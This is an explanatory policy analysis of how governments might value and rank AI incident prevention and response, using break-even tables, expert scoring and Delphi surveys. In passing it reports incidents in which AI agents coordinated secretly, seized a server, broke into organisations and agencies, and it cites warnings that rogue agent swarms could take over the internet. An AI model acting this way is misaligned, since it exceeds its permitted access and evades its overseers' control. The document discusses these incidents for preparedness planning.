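*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, a US research organisation. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The scenario was a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants had to work out what it meant for national security, discuss possible responses and recommend one to the president.

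Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they thought the attack came from China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or somebody else. Asking China to help shut down a rogue agent, for example, would make little sense if China had launched the attack. Participants therefore wanted to be able to identify the attacker quickly.

Technicians at Hugging Face could cut off the intruder without identifying it, because blocking access works the same way against a criminal, a foreign spy or an AI agent. But a government considering sanctions or military action needs to know who was responsible, and attribution can be slow. In the July breach, nine days passed before anyone named the source, and that happened only when two cooperating companies compared the credentials they had found. A government that suspected a hostile state could hardly count on such cooperation.

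Many participants thought that current capabilities would not be enough. If rogue agents really were behind such an attack, they might already have spread so widely that an effective response was nearly impossible. The participants named three things they would want in place beforehand:

- rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, which would shorten detection and attribution
- more resilient critical infrastructure, which would lower the ceiling on the harm and make a shutdown less costly
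- a detailed response plan, which would shorten the decision

All three are response measures under the sorting test. Participants' preference for response partly reflects how the exercise was designed. It began after the attack, when prevention had already failed, so they had little reason to ask whether stricter testing would have been a better use of the money. RAND's designers also decided how far the agents had spread, and a more contained attack might have made response look more promising. The four runs show what people in such a role would want, but not whether it would have changed the outcome.

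### Gaps in preparedness

In a RAND report published a year before the Hugging Face breach, Somani and colleagues found that governments and developers had no common framework for analysing loss-of-control incidents and did not agree on which capabilities or warning signs mattered most. They also cautioned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, and that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough.

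The events of 2026 closely fit the first of these findings. At OpenAI, agents were passing each other messages and seizing control of a server, and responders treated this as a software fault and repaired it. At Services Australia, the security team treated a break-in by an autonomous agent as an ordinary website flaw. When a minister's adviser asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, its security chief replied that the initial effort had gone into verifying and fixing the problem. Both teams were competent at handling the kind of incident they thought they had, but neither had instructions for judging when an AI agent's involvement made it a different kind.

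Clear instructions like these cost much less than new monitoring systems or standing teams. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. OpenAI is now drawing up severity-based triggers that would cover attempts to cross a security boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It also plans to specify who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve its return to service.

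Governments have moved more slowly. A review ordered by Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese produced 18 recommendations, including reporting deadlines for AI incidents and a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The government accepted all 18 in November 2026, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations only ask officials to consider a reporting rule. Developers in Australia still have no new duty to report incidents, and the government has set no date for one.

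## Cost-benefit and break-even analysis

Planners have to decide whether to pay for a containment team even though the incidents of 2026 do not establish what one is worth. Many governments judge public spending with cost-benefit analysis, which means valuing all of a measure's costs and benefits in money and comparing the two totals.

In the running example, an ordinary incident has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year and does $10 billion of harm. Suppose the prevention programme and the response programme each cost $100 million a year. Prevention saves $300 million, for a net benefit of $200 million, and response saves $400 million, for a net benefit of $300 million. The ratios of benefit to cost are 3 and 4, but ratios can mislead when programmes differ in size. A reporting rule that costs $10 million and saves $80 million has a ratio of 8 but a net benefit of only $70 million,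 so a government that could choose only one of the three would gain most from the response programme.

Some measures cost money now but save it over many years, so analysts discount later savings, counting them for less than immediate ones. Suppose that hardening hospitals costs $1 billion, lasts 20 years and saves $700 million per incident. If an incident happens about once every ten years, the hardening saves an average of $70 million a year. Spread over 20 years, its cost is $67 million a year at a discount rate of 3 per cent and $94 million at 7 per cent, so it is worth buying only at the lower rate. The choice of rate matters less for testing, because this year's tests prevent incidents soon afterwards.

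The savings may also shrink with time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls after a leading developer demonstrates it, which gives more and more actors a reason to acquire it. Suppose controls on access cost $100 million a year and at first make the $10 billion incident 1.5 percentage points less likely, which saves an expected $150 million. If their effect shrinks by a fifth each year, they save $120 million in the second year and $96 million in the third. That is less than they cost, so a planner who judged them only by their first year would keep paying for them too long.

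### What must be true for a measure to pay

Cost-benefit analysis needs a probability, and experts on AI risk do not agree on one. Break-even analysis starts from the cost instead and works out what would have to be true for the measure to pay:

- prevention pays if (cut in p) × c ≥ annual cost
- response pays if p × (cut in c) ≥ annual cost

To break even, a prevention programme that costs $100 million a year and targets a $10 billion incident must cut the annual probability of the incident by at least one percentage point, say from 10 per cent to 9. A response programme that costs the same and reduces the harm by $4 billion per incident breaks even if the annual probability is at least 2.5 per cent, or one incident in forty years on average. Two officials who put the probability at 5 per cent and 20 per cent can therefore agree to fund the response programme without settling their dispute.

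These two thresholds are hard to compare because one concerns the effect of a programme and the other the frequency of incidents. If prevention removes 30 per cent of the probability of an incident, however high or low it is, the planner can express both thresholds as a minimum annual probability.

| Decision | Annual probability at which it pays |
|---|---|
| Buy response alone | 2.5% |
| Buy prevention alone | 3.3% |
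| Add response when prevention is in place | 3.6% |
| Add prevention when response is in place | 5.6% |

The thresholds are higher in the last two rows because each programme leaves less harm for the other to remove. At a probability of 4 per cent, either programme is worth its cost by itself, but the government should buy only the response programme. If separate ministries each assessed their own programme in isolation, they would buy both, and the country would be $28 million a year worse off than with response alone.

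A planner can also calculate how effective the response programme must be to break even. If the annual probability of an incident is 10 per cent, the programme needs to save $1 billion per incident, a tenth of the harm, so it would still break even if the assumed 40 per cent reduction were four times too high. This margin matters because nobody has measured how much a real containment team reduces harm, and a long response delay could bring that reduction close to zero.

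Break-even analysis settles a decision only when the plausible values all fall on one side of the threshold. If experts' estimates ran from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, the experts would still need to debate whether the true value was above or below the 2.5 per cent threshold.

### Costs that planners often leave out

Stricter testing can delay useful products. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the international duty to regulate AI, quotes McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against current regulation of AI for existential risks because it would hold back a technology with extraordinary benefits. Suppose each year's new model would be worth $2.4 billion a year to its users and the tests delay it by a month. The delay costs $200 million, which raises the annual cost of prevention from $100 million to $300 million. To break even, the programme must then cut the probability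 by three percentage points instead of one. The running example assumes a three-point cut, so the programme's net benefit is zero.

Incidents cause delays too. OpenAI halted training after its agents broke into other organisations, and a planner who counts the delays that testing causes should also count the pauses it prevents. In the same example, a year's suspension of the model after an incident would add $2.4 billion to c and lower the required cut from 3 percentage points to about 2.4.

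Response capacity costs money even when it is idle, which is most of the time. At the break-even probability of 2.5 per cent a year, the government spends an average of $4 billion on the team per incident, which is the amount the team saves. If the annual probability is 10 per cent, there is still a 35 per cent chance of ten years without an incident, so ministers may be tempted to close a team that is worth funding. The cost of idle capacity also depends on what else the staff could do. It is lower if they respond to ordinary cyberattacks in quiet months, and higher than their salaries if the government has taken scarce engineers away from work that would have prevented incidents.

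False alarms add to the cost of monitoring and shutdown. If the response team orders two needless shutdowns a year, at $50 million each, its annual cost doubles to $200 million, and the annual chance of an incident must be at least 5 per cent for the team to break even. Prevention can also produce false alarms, since a test may reject a safe model. Users then lose the model's benefits until the developer or the regulator discovers the mistake.

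### Break-even analysis of AI incidents

Jackson and Frelinger (2025) apply this logic to AI most directly in the RAND report *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*. They work out under what conditions preventing AI incidents, mitigating them or responding to them would be worth the money. Their scenarios draw on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with costs ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more, as Jackson (2026) recounts in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*.

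Break-even values vary greatly with severity. The table below gives them for a measure that costs $100 million a year, again assuming that response removes 40 per cent of the harm.

| Harm per incident | Prevention must avert at least | Response pays if incidents happen at least |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 incidents a year | 25 times a year |
| $1 billion | 1 incident in 10 years | once in 4 years |
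| $10 billion | 1 incident in 100 years | once in 40 years |
| $300 billion | 1 incident in 3,000 years | once in 1,200 years |
| $1 trillion | 1 incident in 10,000 years | once in 4,000 years |

In principle, planners can check the conditions in the top rows against experience, but the records are poor. Oxford Economics' *Mapping the unknown* points out that public databases of AI incidents rely on volunteers' submissions and apply inconsistent standards. The consultancy has drafted a preliminary framework for measuring what incidents cost, starting with the US financial sector.

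The conditions in the bottom rows are easy to meet on paper but almost impossible to check. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", while Greg Notch, the technology chief of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. If Amodei's figure is right, a testing programme has to avert only one such incident in about 3,000 years to break even, which is too rare for experience to show whether it does. The 40 per cent assumption for response also becomes less plausible further down the table, because by the time an incident reaches $300 billion, the first attempts to contain it have probably failed.

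A measure may be worth its cost because of its combined effect on several rows. A RAND study from March 2026, summarised in Society Speaks' *Realitätsprüfung einer großen nationalen F&E-Investition* (2026), uses break-even analysis to examine a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI, varying the assumptions about risks, benefits and costs together. If a research programme costs $10 billion and its results stay useful for ten years, it must save $1 billion a year to break even, ignoring discounting. In the running example, the ordinary incident and the rare trillion-dollar catastrophe together have an expected loss of $3 billion a year, so the programme breaks even if it reduces both by a third. If more reliable AI also brings users an extra $500 million a year, a reduction of one sixth is enough. A planner who left out both the catastrophe and the extra benefits would conclude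 that the research had to eliminate ordinary incidents altogether to break even.

### Spending against existential risk

Economists have also asked how much society should pay to avoid an AI catastrophe that kills everyone. They start from the value that policymakers put on reducing small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. By that standard, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year.

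Jones adds that this depends on how effective the spending is. If GDP per person is about $90,000, spending 5 per cent of it for 20 years costs each person $90,000. That breaks even only if it lowers the risk by 0.9 percentage points, almost all of the original 1 per cent. Spending 1 per cent of GDP costs $18,000 and breaks even with a cut of only 0.18 points. This lower level of spending is close to Jones's more cautious finding that most of the scenarios in a fuller model justify at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, without counting future generations.

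Jones also varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations. Stanford GSB (2026), where Jones teaches, reports that optimal spending averaged slightly above 8 per cent of GDP but was zero in about a third of the scenarios. Whether to spend at all therefore depends on the assumptions. Spending nothing is best when the first dollar would lower the risk too little to justify it, so research on whether safety measures work could be worth a great deal before anyone commits 8 per cent of GDP to them. Jones did the research before taking leave to work at Anthropic, according to Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*

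Jones supports the argument with the precedent of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. This supports the $10 million figure less than it seems to, because at $10 million per life, avoiding that risk would have been worth $30,000 per person, whereas 4 per cent of GDP was about $2,600 per person. The country may have spent too little, or people may value protection from a shared catastrophe at less than the official figure.

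*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a higher figure. In its model, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even at the low odds given by Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for his scepticism about such dangers. The paper concludes that underinvestment in AI safety is colossal. But the model assumes that the spending removes the risk completely, so it gives the most that society should pay for a perfect measure. A programme that removed a tenth of a small risk would be worth only about a tenth as much, and the model doesn't estimate how much risk real programmes remove.

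Neither model shows how to divide money between prevention and response. Harm is all or nothing in both models, so a stricter test and a containment team have the same value if they lower the probability of extinction equally. The results concern the size of the total budget.

### Resilience and the net benefit of AI

Incidents that fall far short of extinction could still offset much of what a country gains from AI. Jackson considers four scenarios in which AI brings large benefits but incidents impose different costs: occasional small "fires" with a significant net benefit, a small net benefit, a small net cost, and a "firestorm" whose costs greatly exceed the benefits. Jackson supposes that one country or company gets advanced AI before a runner-up, but the runner-up is more resilient, so its incidents cost 5 per cent less. In Jackson's illustration, the runner-up overtakes the leader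 in both middle scenarios.

The result depends on how close the costs are to the benefits. The table below uses invented figures to fill in Jackson's scenarios. In it, AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and the leader starts five years earlier.

| Scenario | Leader's annual incident costs | Leader's annual net benefit | Runner-up's annual net benefit | When the runner-up is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
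| Significant net benefit | 20 | 80 | 81 | after 405 years |
| Small net benefit | 97 | 3 | 7.85 | after about 8 years |
| Small net cost | 103 | −3 | 2.15 | from the start |
| Significant net cost | 200 | −100 | −90 | from the start |

A 5 per cent advantage cannot make up for the lost years when incidents are rare and cost little, but it more than doubles the net benefit when the costs of incidents nearly equal the benefits. In the worst scenario, the runner-up does better than the leader, but it would have done better still without AI.

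Jackson's example assumes the advantage costs nothing. Under the break-even rule, the runner-up should pay at most 1 unit a year for it in the mildest scenario, 4.85 or 5.15 in the middle ones, and 10 in the worst. A country that doesn't know which scenario it faces can therefore justify buying resilience that costs less than 1 unit a year, since it would be worth the cost in all of them.

Most of the measures Jackson has in mind are response measures, such as the equivalents of firefighting and of firebreaks, which limit how far an incident spreads. In the worse scenarios, countries suffer repeatedly from incidents that began elsewhere. If half the incidents in the running example start with foreign models that the government cannot test, a domestic testing programme cuts the probability of an incident by 15 per cent instead of 30, so it breaks even only if the annual probability is at least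 6.7 per cent. The threshold for response stays at 2.5 per cent if the team can contain foreign and domestic incidents equally well.

Jackson deliberately leaves out how costs and benefits are distributed within a country, as cost-benefit analysis usually does. A programme can have a positive net benefit because it protects shareholders of AI companies from losses while hospital patients bear the remaining risk, and the total does not show this.

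### Returns measured in other fields

Advocates of early spending often cite returns from disaster policy. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) used US data on disaster damage, government spending and election results. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness avoids about $15 of future damage. They also found that voters reward the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness before one, which gives politicians a reason to neglect preparedness despite its higher return.

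The US National Institute of Building Sciences, in *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), estimated that federal mitigation grants save $6 for every dollar spent and that adopting modern building codes saves $11. Its engineers modelled how buildings would perform in floods, storms, earthquakes and fires, with and without the improvements, and added up the avoided repairs, injuries, deaths and lost business. They did not compare places that had received money with places that had not. The gap between $6 and $15 is not surprising, because the studies covered different measures and used different methods, and places that receive preparedness money may differ in other ways that affect their later damage.

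Both figures come from studies that compare hardening before a disaster with repair or relief afterwards, and both studies favour hardening. But stronger roofs and raised houses only reduce the damage a hurricane does, so neither figure measures prevention in the sense used for AI incidents. If the storm is the top event in the bow-tie, all the spending in both studies went to limiting harm. An official who quotes these studies to justify stricter testing of AI models, which is a preventive measure, is using evidence for measures that limit harm.

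Pandemic research offers a closer comparison, because people can stop some diseases from reaching humans. *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) examined better surveillance of viruses that pass from animals to people, tighter management of the wildlife trade and less deforestation. Together these would cost less than a twentieth of the value of the lives lost each year to new viruses from animals. Since this figure compares the cost with the whole loss rather than the part the measures would prevent, it is a break-even value, and the measures pay for themselves in lives saved if they prevent at least 5 per cent of the loss. This seems a modest requirement, but nobody has run the programme and measured the result.

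There are further reasons why such ratios may not hold for AI:

- Engineers have long records of floods and can estimate how often a river will reach a given height. AI incidents have a short record, and the systems that cause them change every few months.
- A river does not look for the lowest point in a new wall, but attackers look for the hospital without backups. Hardening one target may move some of the harm elsewhere.
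- Averages describe projects that somebody chose to fund, often because they promised a high return. The next project may do worse, and the proportional rule for dividing a budget depends on the next dollar.

The disaster figures are most relevant to measures that work whatever caused the damage, such as backup generators.

### Objections to the method

The most common complaint is that analysts invent the probabilities. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* notes that even insurers struggle to estimate them, because the threats are new and there is little evidence. In 2026, a body that writes standard terms for the insurance industry released a template that excludes damage by generative AI from a wide range of claims. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts cannot even list the possible events for frontier AI, and that probabilities lose much of their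 meaning without a settled list of outcomes. It proposes constructing plausible catastrophes systematically, then estimating the losses and probability of each.

As part of its terrorism insurance programme, the US government already requires insurers to estimate losses each year from attacks that have never happened, such as a bomb laced with radioactive caesium in Atlanta or a cyberattack that disables several cloud-computing platforms at once. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the government copy this programme for AI. As Carpenter describes it, insurers estimate total losses, which provides a value for c. Break-even analysis can then use c to find the probability at which a measure would pay for itself.

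An exercise like this could favour response by accident. Insurers could price the cloud attack with and without offline backups at hospitals, and the difference would be the cut in c. They have no comparable way to price a stricter test, because it cuts p instead. A finance ministry that funds only what it can measure would then neglect prevention, even if prevention was the better investment.

Break-even analysis only partly answers the objection that the probabilities are invented. To apply the prevention condition, analysts still have to estimate how much a measure would reduce p, which is often harder than estimating p itself. The method also works best for one scenario at a time, so it does not help with events that nobody has imagined. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, saw "huge uncertainty" about the underlying values in Jones's model but advised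 against abandoning important problems for lack of data. A calculation that states its guesses is at least easier to correct than a minister's unexplained preference. When the guesses span too wide a range, there are other decision rules that don't require probabilities.

Heavy tails cause a different problem, which is that planners can underestimate the expected loss. A distribution of losses has a heavy tail if rare, very large losses account for much of the total. Suppose losses range from $10 million to $1 trillion, and an incident ten times as costly is always a tenth as likely. Each tenfold range contributes a fifth of the expected loss, so a planner who ignored incidents above $10 billion would miss two fifths of it. If an incident ten times as costly is instead about a third as likely, incidents above $100 billion contribute more than two thirds of the expected loss, and an average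 taken over decades of small incidents would be far too low.

A planner can partly handle this by deliberately leaving out the tail. If a measure's benefits exceed its cost when the planner counts only losses up to $10 billion, counting larger losses can only strengthen the case, unless the measure makes catastrophes worse. A measure that fails this limited test may still be worth buying for its effect on catastrophes. The test can also rank two measures in the wrong order. In the running example, response ranks first only when the planner leaves out the catastrophe.

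Some people object to putting a price on lives. Defenders reply that governments do so implicitly when they decide what to fund. A government that declines to spend $100 million a year on a programme expected to save ten lives a year has implicitly valued each life at less than $10 million. The price chosen also changes the results. If the $4 billion that response saves per incident consists of 400 lives at $10 million each, halving the value of a life raises the break-even probability from 2.5 to 5 per cent.

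The $10 million figure comes from choices about small risks to individuals, and it may not extend to the death of everyone, which would leave no family or country to recover. A measure that passes a break-even test is better than nothing, but it is not necessarily the best use of the money. Some health programmes in poor countries save a life for a few thousand dollars, so a planner with a fixed budget has to compare AI safety with alternatives like these.

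Cost-effectiveness analysis avoids putting a price on harm by fixing the goal first and looking for the cheapest way to reach it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends it over full cost-benefit analysis where there is a risk of catastrophic damage. A government could decide, for example, to halve the expected number of deaths from AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, then compare what testing, generators and faster shutdown would each cost to do so. The analyst still has to estimate how far each measure lowers p or c, and someone else has to justify the target.

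## Ranking measures by expert judgement and scoring

Planners often have to ask experts how far a measure would lower p or c, because few records exist. Some of a measure's effects may also have no agreed price, such as the loss of privacy when a developer's staff read users' conversations. Planners can still compare measures using multi-criteria decision analysis, in which a panel scores each measure on several criteria, gives each criterion a weight and adds up the weighted scores.

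### Scoring three measures

The panel first chooses criteria, then describes how each measure performs against them. Suppose a ministry's panel is comparing testing before release, monitoring after release and an emergency response team, and chooses effectiveness, feasibility, cost and side effects as its criteria. Assume that testing and the response team avert as much harm as the prevention and response programmes in the running example, respectively, counting both the ordinary incident and the rare catastrophe.

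| Measure | Harm averted per year | Chance of operating within two years | Annual cost | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | $900m | 40% | $100m | Useful models reach users a month late |
| Monitoring after release | $700m | 70% | $150m | Staff read some users' private data |
| Emergency response team | $400m | 90% | $100m | Two needless shutdowns a year |

The panel then turns these descriptions into scores. On each criterion, the worst measure gets 0 and the best gets 100. Monitoring averts $300 million more than the team, out of a range of $500 million, so it scores 60 for effectiveness. For side effects, the panel has to use its judgement. It considers the delay worst and the needless shutdowns mildest, and places the loss of privacy halfway between them.

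Panels most easily go wrong when they set weights for the criteria. Officials asked how important cost is will probably answer "very", whether the options differ by $50 million or $5 billion. It is better to ask how much it would matter to move from the worst performance on a criterion to the best, a change analysts call a swing. To compare swings, each official imagines a measure that performs worst on every criterion and decides which criterion to improve first.

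Suppose the first official most values raising the harm averted from $400 million to $900 million, and gives that swing 100 points. This official values the swing in feasibility a third as much, and the swings in cost and side effects a sixth as much each. Scaled to add up to 100 per cent, the weights are 60 for harm averted, 20 for feasibility, 10 for cost and 10 for side effects. A second official worries more about feasibility and side effects, and arrives at 40 for harm averted, 30 for feasibility, 10 for cost and 20 for side effects.

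| Measure | Effectiveness | Feasibility | Cost | Side effects | Total, first official | Total, second official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 70 | 50 |
| Monitoring | 60 | 60 | 0 | 50 | 53 | 52 |
| Response team | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 60 |

The officials agree on every score, and both give effectiveness the largest weight, yet they rank the three measures in opposite orders.

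A sensitivity test shows how far the weights can move before the order changes. If the weight on cost stays at 10 per cent, testing ranks above the team whenever the weight on effectiveness is above 45 per cent. The officials can then argue about that one number instead of all four. They can also check how their weights trade cost against harm in dollars. The first official's weights treat a $50 million saving as equal to about $83 million of averted harm, and the second's treat it as equal to $125 million. An official who finds that trade-off unreasonable has reason to change the weights.

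Averaging the two officials' totals would hide their disagreement. Testing would rank first with 60, followed by monitoring with 52.5 and the team with 50, even though the second official ranks testing last. The workshop procedure in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) averages totals this way across participants with different weights, all played by a single AI system. Simulated participants may be an easy way to try out different weights, but agreement among them is not independent evidence because they all come from the same model.

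### How the totals can mislead

Double counting occurs when two criteria measure the same thing. Suppose the first official's ministry splits feasibility into political support, legal authority and ease of introduction, and gives each the full weight that feasibility had. If the measures score the same on all three as they did on feasibility, the team rises to first place with 57, followed by monitoring with 55 and testing with 50. The ranking changes only because feasibility now counts three times. The ministry could avoid this by dividing the original weight among the three criteria.

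Double counting can also happen between criteria that look different. The table lists the delay to useful models as a side effect, but the earlier cost-benefit calculation included it in the cost of testing. A panel that counted the delay under both criteria would penalise testing for it twice.

Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the ranking. Suppose a fourth measure costs $650 million a year and is mediocre on everything else. Monitoring, at $150 million, now looks cheap by comparison, so its cost score rises from 0 to 91. If the second official's weights stay the same, monitoring's total rises to 61 and it overtakes the team. Keeping the old weight on cost is a mistake, because the swing in cost has grown from $50 million to $550 million. If the official gives the larger swing eleven times as many points, the original order returns.

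Adding up scores also lets a strength on one criterion make up for a weakness on another, which is sometimes wrong. A measure that never starts operating averts no harm, however effective it would have been. If feasibility means the chance that a measure will operate, the analyst should multiply the harm averted by that chance. Testing and the team would then each avert an expected $360 million a year, and monitoring would avert $490 million. Monitoring would therefore rank first, which it does not do under either official's weights. The analyst could instead apply pass-or-fail criteria before scoring anything, as *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) does.

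Scoring does not remove the need to estimate probabilities either. Testing scores highest on effectiveness only because the panel counted the rare catastrophe. If the panel had left it out, the team would avert more harm than testing and score at least as well on every other criterion, so no set of weights could put testing ahead.

### Two meanings of "effectiveness"

Expert panels often rate effectiveness without being given a definition, so one expert may take it to mean fewer incidents and another less harm per incident. The table avoids this problem too, by defining effectiveness as the harm averted in a year.

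In the running example, testing changes only the number of incidents and the team changes only the harm of each one. Experts who take the question to be about fewer incidents would give testing 100 and the team 0, and those who take it to be about less harm per incident would do the opposite. If eight out of ten experts read it the first way, testing averages 80 and the team 20. These averages show only how the experts read the question, though they could be mistaken for a judgement of the measures.

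Telling everyone to rate "harm per incident" would not solve the problem, because effective prevention can raise that figure. Suppose a country has nine incidents a year that cost $10 million each and one that costs $1 billion. The average is $109 million. If testing prevents eight of the smaller incidents, the average rises to $505 million, even though the total loss falls by $80 million.

It is safer to ask experts for two percentages, the reduction in the number of incidents and the reduction in the harm from those that still occur, and let an analyst combine them. The experts also need to know which top event to assume and which other measures are already in place.

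### The Delphi method

A meeting is a poor way to collect expert judgements if junior people defer to senior ones. In the Delphi method, researchers instead put the same questions to a panel several times and keep the answers anonymous. After each round, they show the experts the distribution of ratings and the reasons given, and the experts can then revise their own ratings.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains that this reduces the influence of status and the pressure to conform. It also removes disagreements that come from misunderstanding. For example, an expert who had taken "effectiveness" to mean fewer incidents might read a colleague's comment about faster containment and realise they had been answering different questions.

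Researchers have to decide how much agreement counts as consensus. For their ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues required more than 60 per cent of experts to choose the median rating and at least 90 per cent to be within one point of it. If 100 experts used a five-point scale and the median was 4, at least 61 would have to choose 4 and no more than ten could choose 1 or 2.

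A panel can agree and still be wrong. Experts who have read the same papers may share a blind spot, and another round of commenting on each other's views will not reveal it. Experts also drop out between rounds, and if those who disagree most leave first, the remaining panel will look more united even though nobody has changed their mind.

### RAND's ranking of policies

The RAND study *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, March 2026) used the Delphi method to compare policies. It asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy how well each of 11 categories of legal and policy measure would encourage behaviour that makes an AI-caused catastrophe less likely. The experts answered in three rounds during January and February 2025.

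Of the 11 categories, the panel rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising. It rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising. The panel was not very enthusiastic about even the top two, and it considered the desirability and feasibility of most categories uncertain.

By the last round, the experts had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. The doubters may have persuaded others between rounds. A new US administration also took office that January, which may have changed the experts' expectations of the federal government.

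Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest focusing on measures that do not need the federal government. They also recommend well-designed disclosure programmes and safe harbours, which protect researchers from legal action when they look for flaws.

The panel's ratings are useful to someone who has to work with a reluctant legislature, but they are weaker evidence about which measures would reduce risk the most. An expert could believe that mandatory audits would prevent many incidents and still rate them poorly because they seem unlikely to become law. The low rating therefore doesn't show that audits would fail where a government already has the power to require them. The panel also gave its answers more than a year before the Hugging Face breach and California's proposal for emergency shutdowns, so its views on feasibility may be out of date.

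The study cannot rank response against prevention, because the experts judged only how much incentives for AI developers would lower the probability of a catastrophe. Backup power that halved the deaths in a catastrophe would not lower that probability. A containment team might lower it by stopping small incidents before they grew, but such a team is not an incentive for developers, since it works whether or not they change their behaviour.

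An earlier survey, from 2024, had more hopeful results. Its 76 specialists came from fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure and weapons of mass destruction. They rated 27 measures against four of the systemic risks covered by the EU's AI Act, and marked any measure they considered technically infeasible. They judged a wide range of the measures both effective and feasible.

The two results are compatible, because engineers may know how to audit a model while lawyers doubt that any legislature will require it. "Feasibility" therefore needs a definition as much as "effectiveness" does. The optimistic result is also less helpful for dividing a budget, since a planner who is told that many measures work still has to choose among them.

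### A ranking of risks

Saeri and colleagues ran a much larger Delphi study, with 272 experts from 37 countries, but they ranked risks rather than measures. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them. For each of 24 risks, experts who knew the subject divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

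The experts did this for two scenarios. In the first, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the five risks that the experts rated most severe.

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
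| AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

The scenario does not specify any safety measures, so the difference between the columns is not a reliable guide to their value. The difference is largest for competitive pressure, where the probability falls by more than half, but this does not show that measures against competitive pressure work best. Saeri and colleagues kept the description brief on purpose and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. They also note that risks with a high starting probability have more room to fall.

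The figures also do not separate prevention from response. The probability of a catastrophe falls if fewer incidents happen or if responders stop an incident after 10,000 deaths instead of a million. An expert who expected strict testing and one who expected excellent emergency services could therefore give the same answer.

The probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The order of the risks also depends on what the experts are asked. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity, but 8th when all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most.

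Some of the experts' written comments favour prevention. When explaining who should be responsible for dealing with AI risks, experts argued that the most effective interventions are preventive and centralised, and they assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments. Their opinion is informed, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask them to compare, for example, stricter testing with a response team of the same price. Saeri and colleagues state that they did not ask which mitigations would work, and they propose a separate Delphi study of effectiveness and tractability.

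Their results can still help a planner who has already decided to spend on response. The experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors, which suggests looking there first for systems that need hardening.

### A survey that would compare both

No published survey appears to include expert ratings of how much harm prevention and response would each avert for the same money. The 2024 survey perhaps comes closest, because experts answered the same question about all 27 measures. But that question was about "reducing risk", which can mean either fewer incidents or less harmful ones. Mengesha and colleagues rate only what governments can do once a crisis has begun.

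The gap may exist partly because few people have studied both prevention and response. Gruetzemacher observes that discussion of AI safety has focused almost entirely on prevention and on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experts from that field would know much more about tests than about restarting a power grid, and might give response measures low scores because they are unfamiliar with them.

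A better survey would describe a few incidents of different severity, fix the top event and the existing defences, and assign each measure the same budget. Respondents would separately estimate the percentage cut in the probability of the top event and the percentage cut in the harm that follows, so that an analyst could calculate the expected loss averted. The researchers would need to recruit hospital managers, grid operators and emergency planners as well as AI specialists.

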